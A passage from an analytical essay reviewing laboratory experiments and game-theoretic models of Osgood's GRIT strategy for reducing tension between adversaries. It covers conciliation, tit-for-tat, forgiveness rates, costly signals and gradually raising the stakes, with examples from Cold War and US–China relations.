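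The generosity also had to get a quick response to work. A student in a future Hawk pair typically made a few gestures at the start, got nothing back and almost never tried again. Osgood's ninth rule is to persist even without a reply. The Mugwump pairs come closest to showing what happens when one side keeps offering. Few of them made any gestures in the first five games, but many did in games six to ten, usually with only one of the two students making them. None had reached cooperation after 55 games, but some were moving towards it when the experiment ended, and the researchers thought those pairs might have reached it with more time.

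One student's remark shows how a player's interpretation of a concession can change. At first he thought his partner was stupid for letting him win. Later he realized that the partner was trying to get him to turn more factories over so that both could gain.

The researchers also had the students play some games in slow motion, turning no more than two chips at a time over twenty moves. Players could not see each other's intermediate moves, so the slow game was strategically identical to the fast one. Yet pairs who began with the slow game were clearly more likely to become Doves. Pilisuk and colleagues suspected that the slower pace gave students time to rethink the conflict, though boredom might also explain the result. Calling the chips missiles did not affect how pairs ended up.

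Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested Osgood's proposal directly in 1968, in *Inducing Trust*. They compared a conciliatory opponent, which disarmed slightly further than the subject had on the previous move, with one that matched the subject. Both led subjects to cooperate, and the conciliatory opponent had no clear advantage.

*Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) used a harsher game in which players could ask to inspect the other side's weapons, refuse an inspection, or launch a surprise attack that ended the contest. Some players used inspections to deceive. Others attacked out of fear, even when the attack had almost no chance of success, which is broadly consistent with Jervis's account of the security dilemma. But when the opponent played a programmed strategy, matching and conciliation were both markedly effective at moving subjects towards disarmament.

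If matching works as well as a conciliatory strategy, the extra risk of being exploited needs some other justification, such as coping better with mistakes. In the noise experiments by Van Lange and colleagues, a partner who returned slightly more than it had received kept cooperation going despite errors. Pilisuk's opponents made no errors, so his games could not show this advantage.

### Turning the other cheek

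Morton Deutsch, a psychologist at Teachers College, Columbia University, ran a programme for the US Office of Naval Research on how to get adversaries to cooperate. He wanted to know what a cooperative player should do when attacked. In his game, players could work for their own gain, contribute to a joint gain, attack, or defend themselves. He compared three strategies for responding to hostility. A "Turn the Other Cheek" opponent answered attacks with kindness, a "Nonpunitive" opponent defended itself but did not hit back, and a "Deterrent" opponent hit back. Some opponents, called "Reformed Sinners", were aggressive at first and then stopped.

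Subjects cooperated most with the nonpunitive opponent in the first experiment. They tended to exploit the opponent that turned the other cheek. Keiffer and Deutsch's *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* reports Deutsch's explanation that a player should neither return hostility nor let the opponent gain from it.

Deutsch (1967), in *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries*, repeated the experiment because men and women had been unevenly spread across the conditions and he had had to discard many subjects. Those subjects had cooperated so steadily that they never saw how the opponent replied to an attack. He also worried that the experimenters had influenced the subjects, because the results had matched his expectations so closely, so he automated the procedure. The second set of results was very similar, except that turning the other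 cheek worked less well for a Reformed Sinner this time.

A Reformed Sinner is in roughly the position of a government that begins GRIT after years of hostility. Deutsch's results suggest that such a government should not leave attacks unanswered, and Osgood did not ask it to. His second rule preserves the ability to respond proportionately to a local attack, and his fifth rule forbids threats, so together they come close to the nonpunitive strategy.

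Keiffer and Deutsch tried simpler programmes on 192 people recruited from Teachers College and Actors' Equity, the actors' union. One programme always cooperated, one always defected, and one played tit-for-tat. They used six versions of the prisoner's dilemma, including one for three players and one for teams. Tit-for-tat got the most cooperation overall, as it had in an earlier study by Solomon. In five of the six versions, subjects exploited the programme that always cooperated. In the sixth, the way the payoffs were displayed led people to start by cooperating, and the programme's constant cooperation rewarded them for it.

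Each subject met several programmes in turn and believed that each was a different person. But subjects who had just met the always hostile programme treated the next one so differently that Keiffer and Deutsch had to discard all data after each subject's first 30 rounds. This left six individuals or groups for each combination of game and programme, and removed the data most relevant to GRIT, those in which a conciliatory opponent followed a hostile one.

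### Lindskold's experiments

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, did more than anyone else to test GRIT itself. In 1978 he compared Osgood's rules with the existing laboratory research in *Psychological Bulletin* and concluded that the research broadly supported them. Several of his experiments had 30 rounds, in three blocks of ten. The simulated opponent cooperated half the time in the first block, followed the strategy under test in the second, and cooperated in every round of the third.

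In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals each played against one of four programmed opponents. The GRIT opponent made a general statement of its intentions, announced each choice before making it, and retaliated to some extent when subjects exploited it. A competitive opponent used its announcements to deceive. The third opponent played tit-for-tat without any announcements, and the fourth cooperated half the time.

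Both groups and individuals cooperated more with the GRIT opponent than with any of the others. The result for groups matters because governments are groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. But the advantage had vanished by the end of the last block, when all four opponents were cooperating every time without announcing it. Either steady cooperation eventually wins people over without announcements, or GRIT's effect fades once the announcements stop. The two readings have opposite implications for how long a government should keep explaining itself.

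The comparison was also uneven, because only the GRIT and competitive opponents could speak. GRIT may have beaten tit-for-tat because of what the opponent said rather than how it played.

Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, classified 87 subjects as cooperators or competitors and had each face GRIT, tit-for-tat or unbroken cooperation in the middle block of trials. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Competitors responded to its clearly announced policy even though they thought people in general more competitive and less truthful than cooperators did, a suspicion similar to what Osgood found between the superpowers.

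Tit-for-tat failed in this experiment, though it had worked well in studies by Keiffer and Deutsch and by Pilisuk. Lindskold's subjects had first spent ten rounds with an opponent who cooperated half the time whatever they did, so they had no reason to think their own choices mattered. Ten rounds of tit-for-tat may be too few to correct that impression, whereas an announcement corrects it at once. Tit-for-tat probably needs more time or a clearer start, and GRIT's advantage may be largely that it works faster.

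The order of choice affects a subject's risk, because a subject who chooses second already knows that the opponent has cooperated and can exploit this safely, while one who chooses first has to trust the opponent's announcement. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold 1979), 96 subjects chose before, after or at the same time as a simulated opponent. In the middle block, the opponent either followed GRIT or went on cooperating half the time. Subjects cooperated more when the opponent followed GRIT.

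Lindskold and Aronoff studied the effect of relative power in 1980, a question Deutsch had also been studying. Textbooks usually interpret such experiments as showing that conciliation works best when it comes from a side at least as strong as its opponent. Subjects can see a strong player's concession as a choice, but may think a weak player had no alternative. If this also holds for states, GRIT is better started from strength, as Kennedy did, and would help the weaker side less, even though that side often has more reason to want tensions reduced.

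### Conciliation after a fight

Osgood designed GRIT for adversaries who were already hostile, so the most relevant experiments begin with a conflict. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women first threatened a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When a subject imposed the penalty, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points in return, depending on the condition. It then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate.

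At first, subjects whose opponent had taken back ten points cooperated more than those whose opponent had taken back five or twenty. An equal response may have seemed fair, which may have made the opponent's promises easier to believe. But subjects whose opponent had taken nothing back did not cooperate significantly less than those whose opponent had taken back ten. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that a side must prove its toughness before it can be generous. It suggests only that a side that does retaliate should do so neither too much nor too little.

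The advantage of equal retaliation soon faded. Lindskold and colleagues thought this was because the opponent kept its promises even to subjects who exploited them. That fits Deutsch's findings on turning the other cheek, but the 1976 experiment could not test this explanation because it had no version in which the opponent defended itself.

Ten years later, *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates* (Lindskold, Betz and Walters, 1986) reported two studies, with 200 subjects, that began with worse quarrels. In the first study, the opponent either ignored what the subject did for a long time, refused to cooperate at all, answered competition faster than cooperation, or used threats to force cooperation and then exploited it. In the second, it sent threats, insults or challenges. In every case the opponent then began a carefully explained programme of conciliation, and subjects cooperated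 more regardless of how it had behaved before.

At the end of the second study, the opponent went back to competing without announcing it, and the subjects became highly competitive again. Conciliation had changed what they expected from the next round, but it had not built trust that outlasted a betrayal. This is partly reassuring for a government, since people in the same position should be able to stop cooperating quickly if an adversary's policy changes. But it also means that the cooperation GRIT produced in the laboratory lasted only while the opponent cooperated, a problem Kennedy's successors also faced with Khrushchev's successors.

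### More cooperation, and more exploitation

Brian Betz, who had worked on the 1986 study, removed the unfairness in the comparison with tit-for-tat. Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, had 40 men and 40 women play against a simulated opponent that followed either GRIT or tit-for-tat. Half the opponents using each strategy communicated. The game was presented as an arms race and offered six choices instead of two, so players could take steps of different sizes.

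GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew the most. Tit-for-tat with communication did not do as well, so communication alone does not explain GRIT's advantage in the earlier experiments. Communication also made subjects less likely to deceive the GRIT opponent.

But subjects exploited the GRIT opponent more often than the tit-for-tat one. Whether the extra cooperation is worth this depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, a player gains 2 points when a round changes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and loses 1 point when it changes from mutual defection to being exploited. GRIT therefore scores higher as long as subjects exploit it fewer than two extra times for each extra round of mutual cooperation. The tradeoff would be much less favorable for an army that could lose a province when exploited.

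Betz thought GRIT might need changes to prevent exploitation, and an obvious change is to add tit-for-tat. In a later experiment with the same kind of six-choice game, 120 subjects played against either plain GRIT or a mixture of GRIT and tit-for-tat, and the mixture had no advantage. This may be because GRIT already limits its steps to what the other side returns, or because more retaliation makes the conciliatory message less believable, as Osgood feared.

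Pairs of real people seem to arrive at a similar balance without instructions. Santa Barbara's doctoral thesis (1972) examined data from various two-person games and separated the early moves from the stable pattern that followed. The pairs who ended up cooperating at a high level used what Santa Barbara called "cautious trust", which combined cooperative signals with firmness. The study describes what successful pairs did, so it cannot rule out that they were more compatible from the start.

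### Repairing cooperation after a betrayal

Since the 1990s, business school researchers have studied a closely related problem, one party breaking a working arrangement. They have tested apologies and compensation more often than announced strategies. These experiments are relevant to GRIT because many adversaries, such as the two Koreas, have a broken agreement in their past.

In *Once bitten*, Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan questioned the common assumption that a betrayal must set off a spiral of retaliation. Their experiment examined reconciliation after a defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Apologies and offers of penance both helped to re-establish cooperation, according to the summary in *Promises and Lies*.

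A larger follow-up, *When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002), compared explanations with different kinds of material amends. Apologies and simple explanations worked up to a point, but amends that cost the offender something worked better. When the two players had dealt with each other only briefly, admitting the offence also worked better than denying it. The findings support Osgood's view that deeds clarify words, since the payment in these experiments is a small-scale costly signal.

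Admitting fault does not always help. In a 2004 experiment by Peter Kim and colleagues, which *Promises and Lies* also describes, people watched a video of a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. They trusted her more if she apologized than if she denied the accusation when it was one of incompetence, but the reverse was true when it was one of dishonesty. Hostile governments usually accuse each other of bad faith rather than incompetence, so an apology could confirm the other side's worst suspicion. Under GRIT, the initiator avoids this problem by changing its conduct without admitting fault.

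*Promises and Lies* is the closest of these studies to the logic of GRIT. In this experiment, people repeatedly decided whether to trust a partner with money. Untrustworthy partners regained trust by behaving well round after round, and they regained it faster if they promised to change. If they had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even with an apology, a promise and a run of good behaviour. An announced policy is a promise of this kind, so this evidence suggests it should help a government with a record of hostile acts more than one with a record of lying about them. Khrushchev had lied about the missiles in Cuba, which may be one reason his later gestures persuaded Washington only slowly.

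In *Reaching for ripeness*, Barkat (2018) placed people in simulated long-running conflicts over either resources or group identity, in which the other side unilaterally offered either an apology or economic aid. He measured whether people became more ready to negotiate, for example by feeling more empathy or less anger and distrust. The apology worked in the identity conflict and improved five of the six attitudes he measured in the resource conflict. Aid also helped in the identity conflict, but in the resource conflict it did no better than the apology and did not increase empathy.

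In Barkat's experiment, aid did not matter most when the quarrel was about resources, even though it is the more expensive gesture. People may have seen it as part of the bargaining, or as an attempt to buy them off. This result seems to contradict the finding of Bottom and colleagues that material amends work better than words, but Bottom and colleagues observed whether people cooperated, while Barkat asked how they felt about negotiating. A government needs the other side to act, so the behavioural evidence probably deserves more weight.

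### How far the games resemble a rivalry

Most of the experiments on GRIT itself came from Lindskold's laboratory at Ohio University, and Betz had been his co-author. The results agree, but agreement within one research group is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. Pilisuk, who was independent, found a conciliatory opponent effective but did not find it more effective than a matching one. Betz's finding that GRIT works better than tit-for-tat therefore still needs confirmation from other researchers.

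The stakes were tiny. Keiffer and Deutsch's subjects earned about $2.50 on average, and the experimenters paid at least a dollar even to those who lost everything, so nobody could end up worse off for having trusted the opponent. A leader who misjudges an adversary can lose territory, office or lives. Laboratory subjects may therefore respond to conciliation much more readily than governments would. But small stakes also make betrayal feel harmless, as Pilisuk's disarmament campaigner showed, so it isn't clear that real leaders would exploit concessions more.

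Simulated opponents raise a deeper problem, because the initiator follows a script and is not swayed by fear, elections or a general's objections. These experiments show how people respond when GRIT is carried out faithfully, but not whether a real initiator would persist after the second or third rebuff. The students in Pilisuk's Hawk pairs mostly gave up.

The experiments also covered Osgood's rules unevenly. The table sets the ten rules beside what the games allowed.

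| Osgood's rule | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2. Keep the means to retaliate and to defend | Lindskold's GRIT opponent retaliated against some exploitation. Only Pilisuk's 1984 game included a surprise attack |
| 3. Take larger steps only as the other side reciprocates | Most games had just two moves. Pilisuk's and Betz's allowed steps of different sizes |
| 4. Vary the field of the concessions | Not covered, because each game had one kind of move |
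| 5. Make the sincere intent plain | Covered by a general statement at the start |
| 6. Announce each step | Covered best, by Lindskold and Betz |
| 7. Invite a response without naming it | Hardly possible, since a subject had only one way to cooperate |
| 8. Carry out each step as announced | Lindskold and Collins set honest announcements against deceitful ones |
| 9. Persist without a reply | Only for some tens of rounds, in a single sitting |
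| 10. Make steps easy to verify | Usually automatic, because the experimenter reported every choice |

The laboratory evidence is strongest on announcing a policy and keeping to it. It is weakest on the rules that would matter most between states, such as spreading concessions across different fields and persisting for months against a silent opponent. The lack of varied concessions in the experiments also removed a common source of misunderstanding. Subjects in Ohio learned after every round whether the other side had responded, but South Korea's government has to judge this for itself when it is unclear whether North Korea has taken down some loudspeakers.

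## When does making the first concession pay?

Conciliation drew cooperation in most of the laboratory experiments, but Betz's subjects also exploited it more often, so a side can win cooperation and still end up worse off. Whether a first concession is worthwhile depends on how much the side gives up by making it, how likely the other side is to respond, and how much the later rounds matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, one formula can combine these three factors.

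### The price of going first

Suppose A and B have long been defecting against each other, earning 1 point each per round. A decides to cooperate for two rounds, then return to defecting if B has not cooperated by the second. B is either a reciprocator, who copies A's previous move and so cooperates from the second round on, or a committed defector, who never cooperates. A believes B is a reciprocator with probability *q*.

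A also values each round at *d* times the round before it, where *d* lies between 0 and 1. This discount can represent A's impatience or the chance that the dealings will continue for another round. If that chance is 0.9 after each round, the dealings last ten rounds on average, compared with two if it is 0.5.

| Round | A's payoff if B is a reciprocator | A's payoff if B never cooperates | A's payoff from going on defecting |
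|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and later | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In round 1, A loses 1 point whichever kind B is. In round 2, A loses another point if B is a committed defector. That happens with probability 1 − *q*, and A discounts it by *d*, so the expected loss is *d*(1 − *q*). If B is a reciprocator, A gains 2 points in every round from the second onwards. The discounted sum of those gains is 2*d* + 2*d*² + ..., which equals 2*d*/(1 − *d*), and A gets it with probability *q*. The initiative pays if

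2*qd*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1 + *d*(1 − *q*)

With *d* = 0.9, the left side is 18*q* and the right side is 1.9 − 0.9*q*, so *q* must be at least about 0.10. A patient player should try a concession even if it thinks B is almost nine times as likely to be a committed defector as a reciprocator. With *d* = 0.5, *q* must be at least 0.60. Below *d* = 1/3, the concession loses even when B is certain to respond, because later gains count for too little to make up for the first loss.

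These figures apply when A loses only 1 point in each round it is exploited. If A lost 20 in the first round, it could win back at most 18 with *d* = 0.9, so no value of *q* would be high enough. Any damage to A's reputation for resolve would also add to the right side of the formula.

The hardest number to estimate is *q*, and the history of the quarrel helps little. During mutual defection, a reciprocator and a committed defector do the same thing, so A would not learn which one it faces from another ten hostile years. A would find out by making a concession, and it can also look at what B has said it wants. For example, Reagan's rejection of a test ban put *q* near zero for Gorbachev's moratorium.

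Even two reciprocators may each prefer the other to begin. With *d* = 0.9, going first against a known reciprocator is worth 27 points to A, while having B go first is worth 32, because A gets 5 in that round instead of 0. But each round of waiting reduces A's total, so waiting is worthwhile only if B will move within about two rounds. Two sides that both hope to go second can easily wait much longer than that.

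### One cooperative round, or several

If A cooperates once and then goes back to copying, a reciprocator returns the cooperation in the same round that A punishes the reciprocator's last defection. A's payoffs then alternate 0, 5, 0, 5, the same pattern that a single mistake produces. With *d* = 0.9, A earns about 23.7 points this way, compared with 27 from cooperating a second time and 10 from staying in mutual defection.

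The single round's one advantage is that A loses less if B turns out to be a committed defector, so a player with *d* = 0.9 would do better to cooperate only once if *q* were below about 0.21. But this assumes that B keeps copying A however often A exploits it. A government that answered a concession and was exploited in the same round would probably conclude that the concession had been a trap. If B then never cooperated again and A returned to defecting, cooperating for one round would be worthwhile only if *q* were at least about 0.28, compared with 0.10 for two rounds. This supports Osgood's rule that the initiator should persist.

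How long A should persist depends on how slowly B responds. Suppose a reciprocator responds only after seeing a certain number of concessions in a row, and A gives up if the next one also goes unanswered. The table gives the lowest *q* at which the attempt is worthwhile, with *d* = 0.9. The last column assumes that A's early concessions and their payoffs are a tenth of full size, and that both sides move to full cooperation once B has answered one.

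| Concessions before a reciprocator responds | *q* needed, full-size concessions | *q* needed, tenth-size concessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.11 |

Ten full concessions in a row make sense only if A is almost sure of a response, whereas ten small ones need little more confidence than a single large one. This difference is the arithmetic reason for Osgood's preference for small steps. But the last column is also based on the assumption that an adversary who answers a small concession will answer a large one, which an adversary planning to cheat would want A to believe.

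### Forgiving mistakes

After cooperation is restored, a mistaken or misread defection can still restart the conflict. Generous tit-for-tat reduces this risk by always returning cooperation and forgiving each defection with a fixed probability, *g*. If *g* is too large, opponents will defect on purpose and count on being forgiven.

An opponent who defects once and then cooperates again earns 5 instead of 3 in the first round, a gain of 2. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and the opponent then gets 0 instead of 3, an expected loss of 3(1 − *g*). The opponent gains nothing overall if this loss is at least 2, so *g* can be at most one third. An opponent who defects every time gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4*g* on average. This is less than the 3 from cooperating if *g* is under one half. The limit of one third is stricter, so it applies.

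*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) gives the general formula for the forgiveness rate and credits it to Molander. With payoffs T, R, P and S (here 5, 3, 1 and 0), the rate is the smaller of (2R − S − T)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). The derivation ignores discounting. A player who cares less about the next round fears retaliation less, so if *d* is the weight given to the next round, the limit falls from one third to 1 − 2/(3*d*). That is about 0.26 at *d* = 0.9 and zero at *d* = 2/3, so short relationships leave no room for forgiveness.

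After a single mistake between two generous players, the injured player has a one-third chance each round of forgiving and ending the quarrel, so it lasts about three rounds. Two generous players stuck in mutual defection escape in 4.2 rounds on average, because eventually one cooperates by chance and the other responds. That chance cooperation is in effect an unannounced first concession. Under GRIT, the first concession follows a declared policy, so the other side can recognise it as deliberate.

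Generous tit-for-tat owes its strong reputation to computer simulations of evolution, in which strategies that score well become more common. In one simulation of 100 strategies, described in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, near-constant defection seemed about to take over until a strategy close to tit-for-tat displaced it, and generous tit-for-tat then drove out all the others. But Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014), in *Reactive Strategies*, found that this outcome depends on how the model represents reproduction and on how many strategies compete, with defection winning when there are too many. Generosity works well when the other players are already inclined to reciprocate, but poorly when most of them are exploiters.

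Contrite tit-for-tat handles mistakes more exactly by tracking who is at fault. Both players begin in good standing. A player who defects loses good standing, unless only the other player was in bad standing, which makes the defection a fair punishment. A player regains good standing by cooperating. The rule is to cooperate unless only the other player is in bad standing. So if two contrite players agreed that both were to blame for a long quarrel, both would cooperate in the next round.

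*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) compares contrite tit-for-tat with generous tit-for-tat and with Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates whenever the two players made the same move in the previous round. Contrite tit-for-tat can establish itself among constant defectors just as well as plain tit-for-tat can, while the other two do very poorly there. Pavlov, for example, cooperates after every round of mutual defection, so a constant defector exploits it every other round. But contrite tit-for-tat breaks down when the two players disagree about who defected.

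### When each side blames the other

Governments in a long conflict rarely agree on who started it, so Herrera and Kydd built two new strategies that can return to cooperation without settling that question.

Cooperate After Mutual Punishment retaliates when the other side exploits it, but goes back to cooperating after any round in which both defected. Don't Look Back in Anger also retaliates when the other side exploits it or seems to have defected twice in a row. But it cooperates again after two rounds of mutual defection, and when the other side exploits it right after it exploited them, since that pattern suggests the two are trading retaliations.

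That last exception has the same effect as the second cooperative move in the formula. After two rounds of mutual defection against a tit-for-tat player, Don't Look Back in Anger cooperates and is exploited, then retaliates just as the other side cooperates in response. In the next round, the other side defects in return while Don't Look Back in Anger cooperates. Because that defection is an echo of its own, the strategy then cooperates instead of retaliating, and both sides cooperate from then on. Cooperate After Mutual Punishment has no such exception, so the two sides would keep taking turns defecting.

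Herrera and Kydd ran a tournament of nine strategies in 200-round games with payoffs of 6, 5, 2 and 1, then let successful strategies spread over 1,000 generations. They repeated this for every combination of error rates from 0 to 15% for botched moves and misread moves. Don't Look Back in Anger became the most common strategy under most conditions. Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, was sometimes the most common when botched moves were rare.

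Don't Look Back in Anger lost points to constant defectors because it kept offering them cooperation every third round. When both kinds of error ran at 10%, it averaged 1.67 a round against a constant defector, less than the 2 it could have had by defecting too, while the defector averaged 3.18. The strategy spread anyway because the forgiving strategies did well enough against one another, and because Tit for Two Tats soon stops cooperating with constant defectors, which denies them easy gains.

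Two features of the tournament favour this result. Mutual cooperation scores much higher than mutual defection, as Herrera and Kydd acknowledge, so getting back to cooperation is worth a lot. Their version of generous tit-for-tat also forgave only 5% of defections, although the formula for the forgiveness rate allows 75% at their payoffs. A more generous version might have done much better, so the tournament is stronger evidence for forgiving without an apology than for any particular way of doing so.

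The American response to the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 has been used to illustrate the strategy. Chinese leaders believed that the West had instigated the protests to bring down the Communist Party, while American leaders regarded the crackdown as an unprovoked attack on peaceful students. Neither side ever accepted the other's account. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and military visits but also secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing to limit the damage. In 1993 President Clinton tied China's trade status to its human rights record. China made a show of arresting activists, and Clinton dropped the condition in May 1994.

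The case shows that cooperation can return without the two sides agreeing on what happened. It is less clear whether the United States was following a forgiving strategy, because a government giving up on sanctions that weren't working would act the same way. The case also differs from GRIT because Washington ended a punishment it had recently begun and did not have to make an opening move in a decades-old rivalry.

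### How large should a step be?

All these strategies assume that a reciprocator will keep reciprocating, but an insincere side may cooperate now to be trusted with something bigger later. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled this problem with costly signals. He found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

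In a later version, from Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, two sides meet twice. A sincere side likes mutual cooperation best, while an insincere one would rather exploit a cooperating partner.

| | Both cooperate | Only this side cooperates | Only this side defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere side | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Insincere side | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

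Each side knows whether it is sincere itself and believes that the other is sincere with probability *t*, its level of trust. The second meeting is for full stakes. Payoffs in the first are *a* times as large, where *a* is the size of the opening step. The opening step works if sincere sides cooperate in it and insincere ones do not, because each side then knows whether the other is sincere before the second meeting.

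A sincere side that takes the step gets 2*a* if the other side is sincere and loses *a* if not. In the second meeting it gets 2 from a sincere partner, so its expected total is *a*(3*t* − 1) + 2*t*. If it defects instead, it gets *a* from a sincere partner but loses the chance of later cooperation, for an expected total of *at*. Taking the step is worthwhile if *a* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

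An insincere side that defects at once expects 2*at* and nothing afterwards. If it fakes sincerity, it gets *a* from a sincere partner and loses *a* to an insincere one, then exploits the sincere partner for 2 in the second meeting. Its expected total is *a*(2*t* − 1) + 2*t*. Faking is not worth it if *a* is at least 2*t*.

A step is therefore both safe enough for a sincere side and too expensive for an insincere one when

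2*t* ≤ *a* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*)

This holds for *t* below one half. Above that, a sincere side trusts the other enough to cooperate at any stakes.

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest step that tells the two kinds apart | Largest step a sincere side will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

If *t* = 0.2 and the step is half the size of the final stakes, a sincere side expects 0.2 from taking the step and 0.1 from defecting, so it takes the step. An insincere side expects 0.1 from faking and 0.2 from defecting, so it defects and reveals itself. If the step were a tenth of the final stakes, an insincere side would expect 0.34 from faking and 0.04 from defecting, so it would fake. If the step were as large as the final stakes, a sincere side would expect 0 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting, so it would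 not take the step.

In this model, some suitable step exists at every level of trust. Kydd uses this result to answer theorists who think states can never reassure one another. But the range of suitable steps narrows quickly as trust falls. At *t* = 0.05, the largest safe step is only about 11% bigger than the smallest informative one, and no government can measure the stakes of a troop withdrawal that finely.

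The range can also be empty. The model assumes that a sincere side and an insincere side lose the same amount when exploited. Suppose a sincere side loses 2 instead of 1, perhaps because it has dismantled its defences while an insincere one has kept a hidden reserve. At *t* = 0.2, the largest step that a sincere side will risk drops to about 0.29, while the smallest informative step stays at 0.40, so no step is both informative and safe enough to take. With these payoffs and that level of trust, the range disappears once a sincere side loses more than 1.5 times as much from exploitation as an insincere one.

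Smaller concessions can be informative if they impose an extra loss on an insincere side, however the other side replies. Scrapping tanks does this to a side that meant to attack with them, and Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks from Eastern Europe was a concession of this kind. If the extra loss equals the loss from being exploited, the smallest informative step falls from 0.40 to 0.20 at the same level of trust. The loss a concession would impose on an insincere side is therefore a better guide to choosing one than size alone.

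Kydd's model simplifies GRIT: both sides choose at the same time, and they meet only twice. It also assumes that people calculate their expected payoffs. Yoder and Haynes tested it on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who could win at most $1 in the second meeting. As predicted, sincere pairs reached cooperation most often when the opening step was neither very small nor very large. When the step was a fifth of the final stakes, fewer than 60% of cooperative moves came from sincere players, so cooperating was weak evidence of sincerity. When the step was twice the final stakes, nearly 85% did.

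Even at the best size, though, only just over 40% of sincere pairs ended up cooperating. When the starting level of trust was one in three, 60 to 80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even at medium stakes. Many subjects were also too pessimistic. Sincere players who had refused to take a worthwhile first step raised their trust less when the other side cooperated. They guessed the other side's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who had taken the step. Their suspicion made them hold back and also made them worse at reading the reply. An initiator should therefore expect a well-chosen step to fail quite often and have another ready.

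### Starting small and growing slowly

When the two sides meet more than twice, the initiator also has to decide how fast to raise the stakes. The economist Joel Watson showed in *Starting Small and Commitment* that two partners who would both honour a long relationship can reach cooperation, however pessimistic they are at first, if they start with low stakes and let them grow.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, analyse a one-sided model that resembles GRIT fairly closely. In each period one player chooses how much to entrust to the other, who either cooperates or betrays, and a betrayal ends the relationship. If the amount entrusted rises quickly, a cheat will cooperate until the stakes are high, but if it rises slowly, he will do better to betray early, when he can do little harm.

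Suppose cooperation pays each side 1 point a period per unit entrusted, and betrayal pays a certain cheat 20 points per unit. With a discount factor *d* of 0.9, cooperating forever is worth only 10 points per unit, so he will betray sooner or later. Betraying now gives him 20 times the present amount. Waiting one period gives him the present amount plus 0.9 × 20 = 18 times the next one. He betrays now only if the next amount is no more than 19/18 of the present one, a rise of about 5.6%. At that rate, going from a tenth of full trust to full trust would take about 43 periods. Getting a cheat to reveal himself immediately requires a slower rise if he has less to gain from betrayal. If it paid him 12 points per unit, the rise could be no more than about 1.9% a period.

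The initiator can learn about the other side quickly or raise the stakes quickly, but not both. The slow pace is hard for governments because their leaders may have only a few years in office, and their adversaries may become a different kind of regime before 43 rounds are over. In the model, the trusting side can also walk away after a betrayal with a loss proportional to the stakes, but a state that has lost a province cannot do that.

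People seem to start small when they can. Hua and Watson cite three experiments on this. In one, by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, subjects who could choose the stakes in a two-period prisoner's dilemma put less at stake first and used this to reach cooperation. In another, by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, players who knew little about their partners built trust when they could raise the stakes gradually.

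Biologists reached a similar idea by studying how unrelated animals come to help each other. In a strategy called raise the stakes, an animal gives a minimal amount at the first meeting and slightly more each time its partner matches or exceeds the gift. In simulations, cooperation emerged under this strategy because a cheat could never gain much from it. *Egg-trading worms start reciprocation with caution, respond with confidence* reports similar behaviour in worms that fertilise each other's eggs. The worms released small clutches when they began an exchange and relatively large ones when they responded to a partner's offer.

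In *The robustness of the "Raise-The-Stakes" strategy*, Van den Bergh and Dewitte tested the strategy on 57 students. In each of ten rounds, a student had 10 coins to keep or give to a partner, and the experimenters doubled every coin given. The partner was a program that either matched the student's last gift or gave one coin less. Students increased their gifts to the matching partner and reduced them to the one that undercut them. They earned an average of 162.6 coins in total with the matching partner, slightly fewer than it did, and 131.9 with the undercutting partner, about as many as it did. Two players who gave nothing would have earned 100 each.

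Unlike the simulated animals, the students opened with much more than the minimum. They had also learned to adjust their gifts by degrees, neither ignoring a small shortfall nor cutting their gifts to nothing, as governments should under Osgood's third rule. But although the theory recommends more forgiveness where errors are likely, the students were less willing to raise the stakes in games where the experimenters warned them that the computers might garble their choices. No choice was actually altered.

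### Trustworthy in small things

Nicholas Wheeler objected to GRIT because an adversary who behaves well on small matters may still cheat on large ones. Kydd's model supports this objection when the concession is too small to distinguish a sincere adversary from an insincere one, since an insincere side should gladly reciprocate it.

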